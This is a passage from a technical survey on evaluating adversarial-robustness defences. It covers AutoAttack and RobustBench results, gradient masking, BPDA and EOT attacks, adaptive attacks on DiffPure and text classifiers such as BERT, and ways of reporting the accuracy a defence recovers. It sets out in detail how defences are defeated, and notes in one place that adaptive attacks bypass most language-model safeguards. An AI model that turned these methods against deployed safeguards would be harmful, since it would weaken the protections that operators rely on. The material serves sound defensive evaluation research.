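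MeanSparse no longer holds the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 75.28% that Bunzel lists as the highest falls to 73.10% under a version of APGD that replaces MeanSparse's misleading gradients with an approximation. That is below the unmodified network's score, so the measurements no longer show any gain from MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. The neural ODE model also scored below the network it was built on, which has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Attacks made on that network and transferred to the neural ODE model reduced the new model's robust accuracy to 64.20%.

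Bartoldson and colleagues' unmodified WideResNet-94-16 therefore leads the CIFAR-10 table, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. All other entries are beaten on both measures except two mixtures of networks, MixedNUTS (95.19% clean, 69.71% robust) and adaptive smoothing (95.23% clean, 68.06% robust). A WideResNet-70-16 trained on generated images leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

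### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often detect a failed attack without knowing a better one. Carlini and colleagues list several results that should not occur if the attack works:

- The model remains accurate at budgets large enough to erase the image. With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. No classifier can then have more than 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a higher measurement proves that the attack failed.
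- Increasing the budget does not make the attack succeed more often, although some images still survive.
- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so this usually means that the gradients are misleading.
- Perturbed images made on a similar model fool the target more often than images made on the target itself.
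- Random noise finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

Averages can hide these failures, so it helps to compare the attacks on each image. There should be very few images where a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails.

AutoAttack automates the black-box check by giving a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the *k*-winners-take-all model, whose robust accuracy Square Attack lowered by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one then lowered it from 18.50% to 7.40%. In the RobustBench table, the warning also appears on the neural ODE model but not on either MeanSparse entry, so the absence of a warning is only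 weak reassurance.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every item on their checklist and still be ineffective. They also recommend testing the attack itself. It should succeed against an undefended version of the same model, and any new attack should also succeed against defences already known to be broken. If an attack fails either test, the fault is probably in its code or settings.

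### Criticism of AutoAttack as a single yardstick

AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. A fixed test can lead researchers to develop defences that defeat it but not other attacks, which is one reason RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks.

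Later attacks have improved on AutoAttack by varying amounts. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites one that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack was designed for models on which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. By contrast, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 points on the leading CIFAR-100 model.

Another objection is that the test is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors could recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, and argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The detection result matters for a system that runs a detector, but an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it,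 which AutoAttack does not do. The result doesn't show that the robust accuracy measured for the classifier alone is wrong.

AutoAttack is also too strong for some comparisons. Hesse and colleagues found that it reduced nearly all ordinarily trained models to below 10% accuracy, which left little to distinguish them, so they used FGSM and PGD instead. This is reasonable for ranking undefended models by how easily they fail, but the scores are not reliable estimates of robust accuracy because both attacks miss errors that AutoAttack finds.

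### Several kinds of perturbation

A model can do well under AutoAttack at the perturbation budget used in training and still fail when the attacker rotates the image or changes its colours. If a defence is presented as generally robust, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing it on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise. RobustBench has separate tables for corruptions such as those that occur naturally in photographs. The tables give accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities, since no attacker is choosing the worst one.

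*MultiRobustBench* (2023) covers attackers who can choose the type of attack. It tested 16 defended models against nine types, including several norms, spatial distortions and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Newer defences had better average robustness over these 180 attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack.

That worst-case result depends heavily on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes. Adding a stronger attack can lower the score but never raise it, and a perturbation that changes what the image shows would lower it unfairly. Talluri, using the author's own testing software, reports a smaller but still substantial gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. Since the gap would change with the strengths chosen, such a test should report the accuracy for each type of perturbation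 at a stated strength, along with the share of images classified correctly under all of them.

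## Accuracy before and after a defence, for each attack and target model

To measure how much a defence contributes, an evaluator has to attack the same target model with and without it. A robust accuracy of 60% could be a gain of 10 percentage points if the undefended model kept 50% under the same attack, or 60 points if its accuracy fell to zero. The comparison needs several attacks and several target models, because a defence that stops one attack on one model may fail against other attacks or on other models.

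### Building the table

The results fit in a table with a row for each attack and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the target's clean accuracy without the defence, its accuracy on attacked inputs without the defence (after-attack accuracy), and its accuracy on attacked inputs with the defence (after-defence accuracy).

Text classifiers are good examples because researchers often test them with several attacks. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and TextBugger can also alter characters. Both look for the words that most affect the model's answer and try replacements until the label changes. They limit how much the text may differ from the original instead of using the budget ε.

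In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran both attacks on three language models trained to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive. One of their defences, TTSO++, divides the model's scores by a temperature of about 10 during training to discourage overconfidence. Each cell below gives clean, after-attack and after-defence accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
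|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.54 / 6.59 / 43.27 | 93.79 / 7.80 / 48.93 | 95.22 / 8.57 / 56.07 |
| TextBugger | 91.54 / 28.08 / 53.27 | 93.79 / 31.52 / 59.91 | 95.22 / 39.65 / 66.23 |
| No attack, with the defence | 91.76 | 94.78 | 95.55 |

The last row shows what the defence does to standard error. In this case it slightly improved clean accuracy on all three models.

### The share of lost accuracy recovered

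A single number can summarise each cell:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{after-defence} - \text{after-attack}}{\text{clean} - \text{after-attack}}$$

A share of 0 means the defence did not help, and a share of 1 means it restored the undefended model's clean accuracy. TTSO++ recovered 43% of the accuracy that BERT lost to TextFooler and 40% of what it lost to TextBugger. BERT's accuracy with the defence is 10 points higher under TextBugger than under TextFooler, but TextBugger also did less damage to the undefended model.

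The share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers can be misleading when an attack does little damage. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, TextFooler lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.24% to 57.98%, and TTSO++ raised it to 63.01%. That gain of 5 points is 38% of the loss, but the same gain on the film reviews would be only 6% of the loss there. If an attack lowers accuracy by only 2 points, a chance variation of 1 point changes the share by 50 percentage points.

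The share also does not count any loss of clean accuracy caused by the defence, because the formula uses only the undefended model's clean accuracy. The share is negative when a defence lowers accuracy under attack. Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling below a set level, lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextBugger from 39.65% to 31.74%, a share of −14%.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, instead report the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the defended and undefended models under the same attack. They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In their main test, the attacker cannot see the defended model's weights but can query it, and uses its outputs to train a substitute network on which to build the attack.

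On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points of accuracy under every attack, and some did worse than no defence. The largest version of BUZz, which combines several networks and rejects an input unless they all agree, gained 66.7 points under one attack but lost 17.1 points of clean accuracy. If all errors matter equally, that trade-off is worthwhile only when more than about a fifth of inputs are attacked. For a defence that can reject inputs, the table should also include the share of clean inputs it rejects.

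Readers need the undefended score to interpret a difference in points. A gain of 10 points is a complete recovery if an attack lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%, but a small one if it lowered accuracy to 5%. Mahmood and colleagues accept a gain of zero when the undefended model already scores about 99% under attack, but expect at least 25 points when it scores about 40%. A table with all the accuracies lets readers calculate both the difference and the share of lost accuracy that the defence recovers.

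### Success rates and their denominators

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of an accuracy. The rate usually covers only the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, since the others were already errors. If a model classifies 90% of inputs correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, its accuracy under attack is

$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.40) = 54\%$$

Subtracting a 40% success rate from 100% gives 60%, which overstates accuracy under attack because it counts as correct some inputs that the model had already misclassified. On SIQA, TextFooler's success rate against the undefended RoBERTa was 18.61%. The model's accuracy under attack was 57.98%, rather than the 81.39% that subtraction would give.

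This mistake can change how defences compare. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate. The paper compares ATINTER, a model that rewrites text before classification, with other defences. One task was MNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The last column below converts the results for the BAE attack into shares of all inputs, assuming that the success rate covers only inputs classified correctly before the attack.

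| Defence | Clean accuracy | Reported "adversarial accuracy" | Accuracy under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| SampleShielder | 41.4% | 41.7% | 17.3% |
| ATINTER | 83.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |

SampleShielder, which classifies random samples of the text and combines the answers, appears to raise accuracy under attack by 22 points. Measured over all inputs, it raises it by only about 1 point and halves clean accuracy. The reported accuracy under attack is higher than the reported clean accuracy, which hints at the problem.

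All the accuracies in a cell should also come from the same inputs. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but accuracy under attack on 1,000 random texts. It reports 94.5% clean accuracy for undefended BERT on news articles, while the attack results imply about 93.6% on the 1,000 texts. This difference is small, but it could distort the share of lost accuracy recovered when an attack lowers accuracy only slightly.

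### Leaving out misclassified images

Some evaluators exclude every input that the undefended model gets wrong, which sets clean accuracy to 100% and inflates all the other figures. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* with 1,000 ImageNet images, of which a ResNet-50 labelled 76% correctly. Their defence replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly outside the main object, and then smooths the image. Researchers later defeated it with attacks designed for it, but the original results show how excluding images affects accuracy. The last two columns below multiply the reported accuracies by 0.76, so the excluded images count as errors.

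| Attack | Reported, no defence | Reported, with defence | All images, no defence | All images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% |
| Iterated FGSM | 14.1% | 83.7% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 91.5% | 19.4% | 69.5% |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 88.0% | 9.2% | 66.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.8% | 92.7% | 3.6% | 70.5% |

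The 92.7% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is equivalent to about 70% of all images. The share recovered is still 92%, because converting to all images multiplies every figure by the same factor. The conversion does change comparisons between target models, since a network with 60% clean accuracy and one with 90% would both start from 100% if each were tested only on the images it labels correctly.

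Prakash and colleagues also report a "destruction rate", the share of successfully attacked images that the defence restores to the correct label. Unlike the share recovered, it does not subtract images that the model still classified correctly after the attack but misclassified after the defence. For FGSM, with a vote over ten runs of the defence, both measures are 76.9%. For iterated FGSM, the destruction rate is 92.7% and the share recovered is 81.0%. These two figures probably come from different settings, because if they came from the same test, the defence would have caused errors on about 10 of every 14 images that survived the attack, although it caused errors on only about 1 in 100 clean images.

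### The worst case, input by input

The table also needs a worst-case row that counts an input as an error if any of the attacks fools the model on it, as an AutoAttack score does. Readers can't calculate this row from the others, which don't show whether the attacks succeed on the same inputs. Suppose a model labels ten inputs correctly, but one attack fools it on inputs 1 to 4 and another on inputs 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, but the worst-case accuracy is 20%, because the model labels only two inputs correctly under both. If both attacks had fooled the model on the same four inputs, the worst-case accuracy would be 60%.

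For two attacks that leave accuracies *a* and *b* on a model with clean accuracy *c*, the worst-case accuracy *w* lies in the range

$$\max(0,\ a+b-c) \;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

For BERT with TTSO++, the published results only show that between 4.8% and 43.3% of the sentences survive both TextFooler and TextBugger. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, because attacks tend to succeed on the same fragile sentences, but the evaluator has to compare the two attacks' results on each sentence to be sure.

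The uncertainty matters when defences rank differently under different attacks. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences for BERT on news articles. Their own defence, FreeLB++, trains the model on perturbed versions of the numbers that represent each word. Another, RanMASK, hides random words and combines the resulting predictions.

| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Average | Worst case, at most |
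|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 44.1% | 37.9% |

FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger, but six other defences beat it under BERT-Attack. Either FreeLB++ or RanMASK could have the higher worst-case accuracy, depending on how much the successful attacks overlap. Publishing the outcome for every input and attack would show which one does, without any new experiments.

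### Static and re-run attacks

An evaluator can make the attacked inputs once, against the undefended model, and reuse them for every defence. This static attack takes little compute, but it favours the defences. A typical text attack stops as soon as the undefended model makes a mistake, so the attacked text often lies just beyond that model's decision boundary, where almost any change to the text or the model might restore the right answer. If the evaluator re-runs the attack against each defended model instead, the attack continues until that model fails or the attack runs out of options.

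In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) re-ran their attacks for each version of their defence. They call this "Transfer Adversarial Evaluation", which is confusing because a transfer attack normally means one made on a different model. Their "after-attack accuracy" for defended models corresponds to after-defence accuracy here.

MaskPure makes 11 copies of a text, hides 30% of the words in each, fills the gaps with a language model and classifies the results. It can combine the 11 predictions in three ways. On news articles, under TextFooler with up to 50 synonyms per word, the choice made a large difference:

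| How MaskPure combines the predictions | Output if nine copies vote "sport" and two "business" | Clean accuracy | After-defence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the probabilities | Depends on each copy's probabilities | 95.6% | 53.5% |
| Reports the share of votes | 82% sport, 18% business | 95.6% | 69.3% |
| Reports only the winner | 100% sport, 0% business | 95.6% | 84.0% |

The undefended model scored 16.5%. The last two methods choose the same label whenever the copies vote the same way, so their accuracy under a static attack would differ only by chance. The gap of almost 15 points arises because TextFooler uses the model's output to decide which word to change next. If MaskPure reports only the winning label, most single-word changes have no visible effect, and TextFooler gets little information for choosing the next word.

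Li and colleagues found the same effect with SAFER, a defence that combines predictions on copies of the text with random synonyms. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it summed the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted votes, with the same clean accuracy. They recommend summing the scores when testing a defence. A re-run attack can therefore still overstate robustness if the defence hides the information that the attack needs. The gains from TTSO++ call for similar caution, because a network trained with its scores divided by 10 produces extreme probabilities if that division is dropped at test time, and these can also hide the effect of small changes.

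The attack settings have to match as well. TextFooler left the undefended news classifier with 16.5% accuracy when allowed 50 synonyms per word, but 29.5% when allowed at most 12. Giving a defence the attacker's list of synonyms also makes it look stronger. In tests by Li and colleagues, this raised accuracy under TextFooler by 11 to 16 points for three defences. Gietz and Kalita copied the results for other defences from another paper and tested MaskPure on only 100 film reviews, so small leads over them are weak evidence that MaskPure is better.

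### Transfer between source and target models

A static attack is a type of transfer attack, in which the attacker constructs the perturbation on a source model and uses it on a different target model. Transfer attacks are realistic because an attacker often cannot see the target's weights, but their success depends heavily on the source model.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, along with 98 undefended ones. They set aside some models as sources and excluded others that did not work with every attack, which left 66 defended CIFAR-10 and 17 defended ImageNet models as targets. The table shows how many points each attack added to the average error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The defended source is the one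 with the median robust accuracy.

| Attack | Undefended source, undefended target | Defended source, undefended target | Undefended source, defended target | Defended source, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 90.59 | 10.57 | 1.59 | 12.77 |
| OPS | 81.61 | 9.55 | 4.61 | 10.12 |
| VNI-FGSM | 79.57 | 23.84 | 3.40 | 17.19 |
| LGV | 92.45 | 85.91 | 3.06 | 6.37 |
| Mean of nine attacks | 71.43 | 20.85 | 2.54 | 9.00 |

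On average, transfer attacks work best when the source and target are both defended or both undefended. The most effective attack from an undefended source raised the defended targets' error by 4.61 points, while the most effective one from a defended source raised it by 17.19. On ImageNet, the increases were 3.67 and 8.15 points. Earlier evaluations of transfer attacks used only undefended sources, so they made defended models look safer than they were.

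The AutoAttack row shows how much a static test can overstate robustness. The defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 86.1% accuracy on perturbations made on undefended source models. When AutoAttack runs directly on each model, the highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench table is only 75.28%.

The attacker's choice of defended source mattered less. Across ten sources of different strengths, Fenaux and colleagues found no strong correlation between a source's robustness and the success of attacks crafted on it, though ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate one. They use "accuracy degradation" to mean the total error under attack, not the increase in error, so their figure of 29.47% for VNI-FGSM on defended targets includes the 12.28% that those models got wrong without any attack.

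Each row of a results table should name the source model as well as the attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, argue that vague descriptions of the attacker's knowledge make attacks hard to compare. They divide that knowledge into information about the model, its data, its training and its defence. Noting what the attacker knows in each category would make a row much easier to interpret.

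### When after-defence accuracy is higher than clean accuracy

Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, test a defence that makes seven copies of each sentence in a film review and five random changes to each copy, such as correcting the spelling, substituting a synonym or dropping a word. It then classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. TextFooler lowered accuracy from 80% to 1%. The defence raised it to 83.2%, which is higher than before the attack, so the share recovered is 104%.

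Such a result is possible if the defence also improves accuracy on unchanged reviews, for instance because voting corrects some ordinary mistakes. Checking this requires the clean accuracy with the defence switched on, which the study does not report. If it were 88%, the attack would still be lowering the defended model's accuracy by about 5 points. If it were below 83.2%, the attack would have made the reviews easier to classify, which would suggest that it was poorly suited to the defended model.

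The three figures may also not all come from the same classifier. Swenor and Kalita made the attacked reviews once, against a BERT model trained on film reviews. They measured the 80% and the after-defence accuracy with a general sentiment-analysis tool, which they do not identify as the same model. Undefended BERT models scored about 92% on film reviews in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Gietz and Kalita, so the tool probably used a different model. In that case, the 1% and the 83.2% come from different classifiers, and many of the attacks might have failed against the tool even without a defence.

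With 100 reviews, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a difference of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance. The study reports 83.2% ± 2.48, but the ± 2.48 is the spread over five runs of the defence on the same attacked reviews, so it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of reviews.

The choice of settings may also have raised the reported accuracy. Under the BAE attack, accuracy was 79% with seven copies and five changes, but 50% with ten copies and five changes. An evaluator who picks the best setting on the test reviews tends to overestimate how well the defence works on new ones. Running the sentiment tool on the attacked reviews without the defence, and on the original reviews with it, would take little compute and resolve most of these doubts.

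## Testing a defence with attacks designed against it

AutoAttack gives accurate results for ordinary adversarially trained networks because its four attacks suit them. A new kind of defence may block those attacks without removing the harmful perturbations they search for, and its score then looks like a robust model's. So an evaluator also needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) compare a final adaptive attack to a test set. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, the evaluator has to attack the new version.

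### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value in an image to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD fails. But a shift of 8 levels still moves about half of the rounded values by 16 levels, and the classifier that receives them is as fragile as before. Hiding harmful perturbations from an attack in this way, without removing them, is called gradient masking.

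Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows four of these defences.

| Defence | Dataset | Obstacle for the attacker | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
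|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable step | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | ImageNet | Non-differentiable, random steps | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

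The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute their claims.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. In the original results, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy but perturbations made on a different model lowered it to 67%, which is a known sign that the white-box attack failed. The corrected accuracy of 30% is also well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding, because the attack used to train the model with the encoding was too weak.

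Some evaluations never attack the defence itself. Prakash and colleagues deliberately made Pixel Deflection non-differentiable, but tested it on perturbations made for the undefended network. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked the defended model and reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a stricter limit than in the original tests. They argue that a defence is of little use if it only resists attackers who are unaware of it, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

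Misleading an attacker can still be worthwhile under a narrow threat model. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the probabilities that a model returns, so that an attacker who estimates gradients from them searches in the wrong direction. The top label never changes, so the model makes the same mistakes and its true robust error stays the same, but the attacker needs more queries to find those mistakes. Javeri and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who rely on output scores, not against white-box attackers.

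### Getting past each obstacle

When a defence is random, the gradient from a single run is partly noise. Evaluators therefore average the gradient over several runs on the same image, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 20 runs shrinks the noise by a factor of about 4.5 and keeps the useful part. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, an attack that averaged ten runs and fixed a numerical fault in the gradients reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defence had dismissed a similar attack on it as computationally impossible.

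An evaluator also needs a rule for counting a random model's errors. Suppose the model mislabels a certain image in 5% of runs, attacked or not. If the evaluator checks the label after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake, the image counts as an error more than 99% of the time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this by saving the perturbed image and classifying it many times. Against the random resizing defence, Athalye and colleagues also tried counting an attack as successful only when the model was wrong in all ten runs, and accuracy still fell to 0%.

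For a non-differentiable step, the evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to get the model's output but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the rounding example, the rounded value is close to the original, so the evaluator can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and use the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations. Using the approximation for the output as well makes the attack much weaker, because it then targets a different model from the one in use.

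The attack also has to include every component that affects the model's prediction. Athalye and Carlini tested a second defence, a neural network that removes noise before classification. Ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% when they computed gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together.

If a defence has several components, the attack's loss should favour perturbations that defeat all of them. For example, suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images, and each perturbation gets a score against each component, which is positive if it defeats that component. A perturbation that scores 10 against the classifier and −1 against the detector fails because the detector rejects it, while one that scores 1 against both succeeds. Adding the scores ranks the failed perturbation higher, but ranking by the lower score gives the right order.

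In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and found that poorly chosen losses were a common fault. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of a baseline model. The designers of almost all 13 had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. In seven cases, they succeeded partly because they targeted the complete defence.

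In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar outcome for 12 language-model defences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites their work as showing that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing safeguards.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71% to about 45%

DiffPure, proposed by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. This is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The purification is random, and it has so many steps that storing them all to compute a gradient takes an impractical amount of memory.

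Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps with a numerical solver instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the solver's accuracy. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients through a purifier with fewer steps and tested the perturbed images on the full one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, and Du and colleagues obtained exact gradients by saving only the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed. All the results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where its clean accuracy is about 90%.

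| Attack | Tested by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it did nothing | Lee and Kim | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 63.60% |
| PGD, shortened purifier | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| PGD, exact gradients | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |
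| APGD, exact gradients, one run per image | Du and colleagues | 45.69% |
| APGD, exact gradients, average of 50 runs | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |

BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because its approximation is poor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure even when there is no attack. AutoAttack also does much worse than PGD with averaged gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to the purifiers' randomness, their memory use and gradients that vanish or explode.

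The lower figures seem close to the lowest that this type of attack can reach. Li and colleagues used 200 steps and averaged 20 runs at each step, and doubling either number changed the result by less than half a point. Both their study and Lee and Kim's tested 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences among the last four rows could be due to chance. DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore about 45%, roughly 25 points below the original claim but still far above that of an undefended network.

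Averaging 50 runs raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered its robust accuracy. The averaged prediction usually matches what the model predicts in most runs, so averaging corrects occasional mistakes on clean images but usually gives the wrong label to an attacked image that the model classifies correctly in only 40% of runs. Under the weaker attack from *DiffAttack*, averaging instead raised measured robust accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%.

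Weak attacks also hid a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, guides the cleaned image to stay close to the input. Lee and Kim compared guidance based on mean squared error, guidance based on structural similarity (SSIM), and no guidance.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
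| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

SSIM guidance raises clean accuracy by 6 points but lowers robust accuracy by almost 32 points under the stronger attack, probably because a purifier that stays close to the input also preserves the perturbation. Under BPDA, guidance seems to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robust accuracy.

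Purification has an advantage over adversarial training because it doesn't require choosing an attack in advance. Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations as well as noise, which raised robust accuracy by 4.4 points on average over DiffPure. They report that their method resists unfamiliar types of attack much better than adversarially trained models.

### Defences that adapt to each input

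Purifiers belong to a larger group of defences that do extra computation on every input, either to clean it or to adjust the model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The attack budget was 8/255, except for the defence that corrects activations, where it was 2/255. The last column shows how much longer classification takes than with the underlying model.

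| Defence | Reported | Corrected | Underlying model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purification with added noise | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purification with an auxiliary network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purification with extra images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purification with a hand-designed objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
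| Single-step purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Correcting activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first four defences made an already robust model weaker. Only the last one added more than 6 points, and its 33.7% is close to the 33.48% that Lee and Kim measured separately. These defences run slowly, so testing them takes a lot of computation, which can itself make them look robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

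A transfer test can overestimate robustness, as it did for the neural ODE. Its designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested the defended model on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no successful perturbation, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. In the re-test, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this method, and 52.2% when they instead maximised the underlying model's loss on every image.

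### A claim of 76.63% without adversarial training

In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 86.81% clean accuracy. The network consists of coupled oscillators, which start in random states and pull one another towards a common rhythm. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on ordinary labelled images. If the result holds, it would beat the leading RobustBench model's 73.71% with about 1/358 of the training computation.

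The evaluation included several attacks:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack's version for random models, 20 runs per gradient | 76.63% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD images made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The white-box attacks were more effective than Square Attack, as they should be if the gradients are useful. But an attack made on a different network, an apparently undefended ResNet-50, was more effective than all of them, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. That attack raised the model's error by 16 points. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack from an undefended source raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by less than 5 points on average. The paper on the defence acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its figure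 further.

The transfer result shows that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below that of the RobustBench leader. If an image counts as an error when either this attack or AutoAttack succeeds, robust accuracy would be between 60.4% and 70.6%, assuming that both attacks used the same images.

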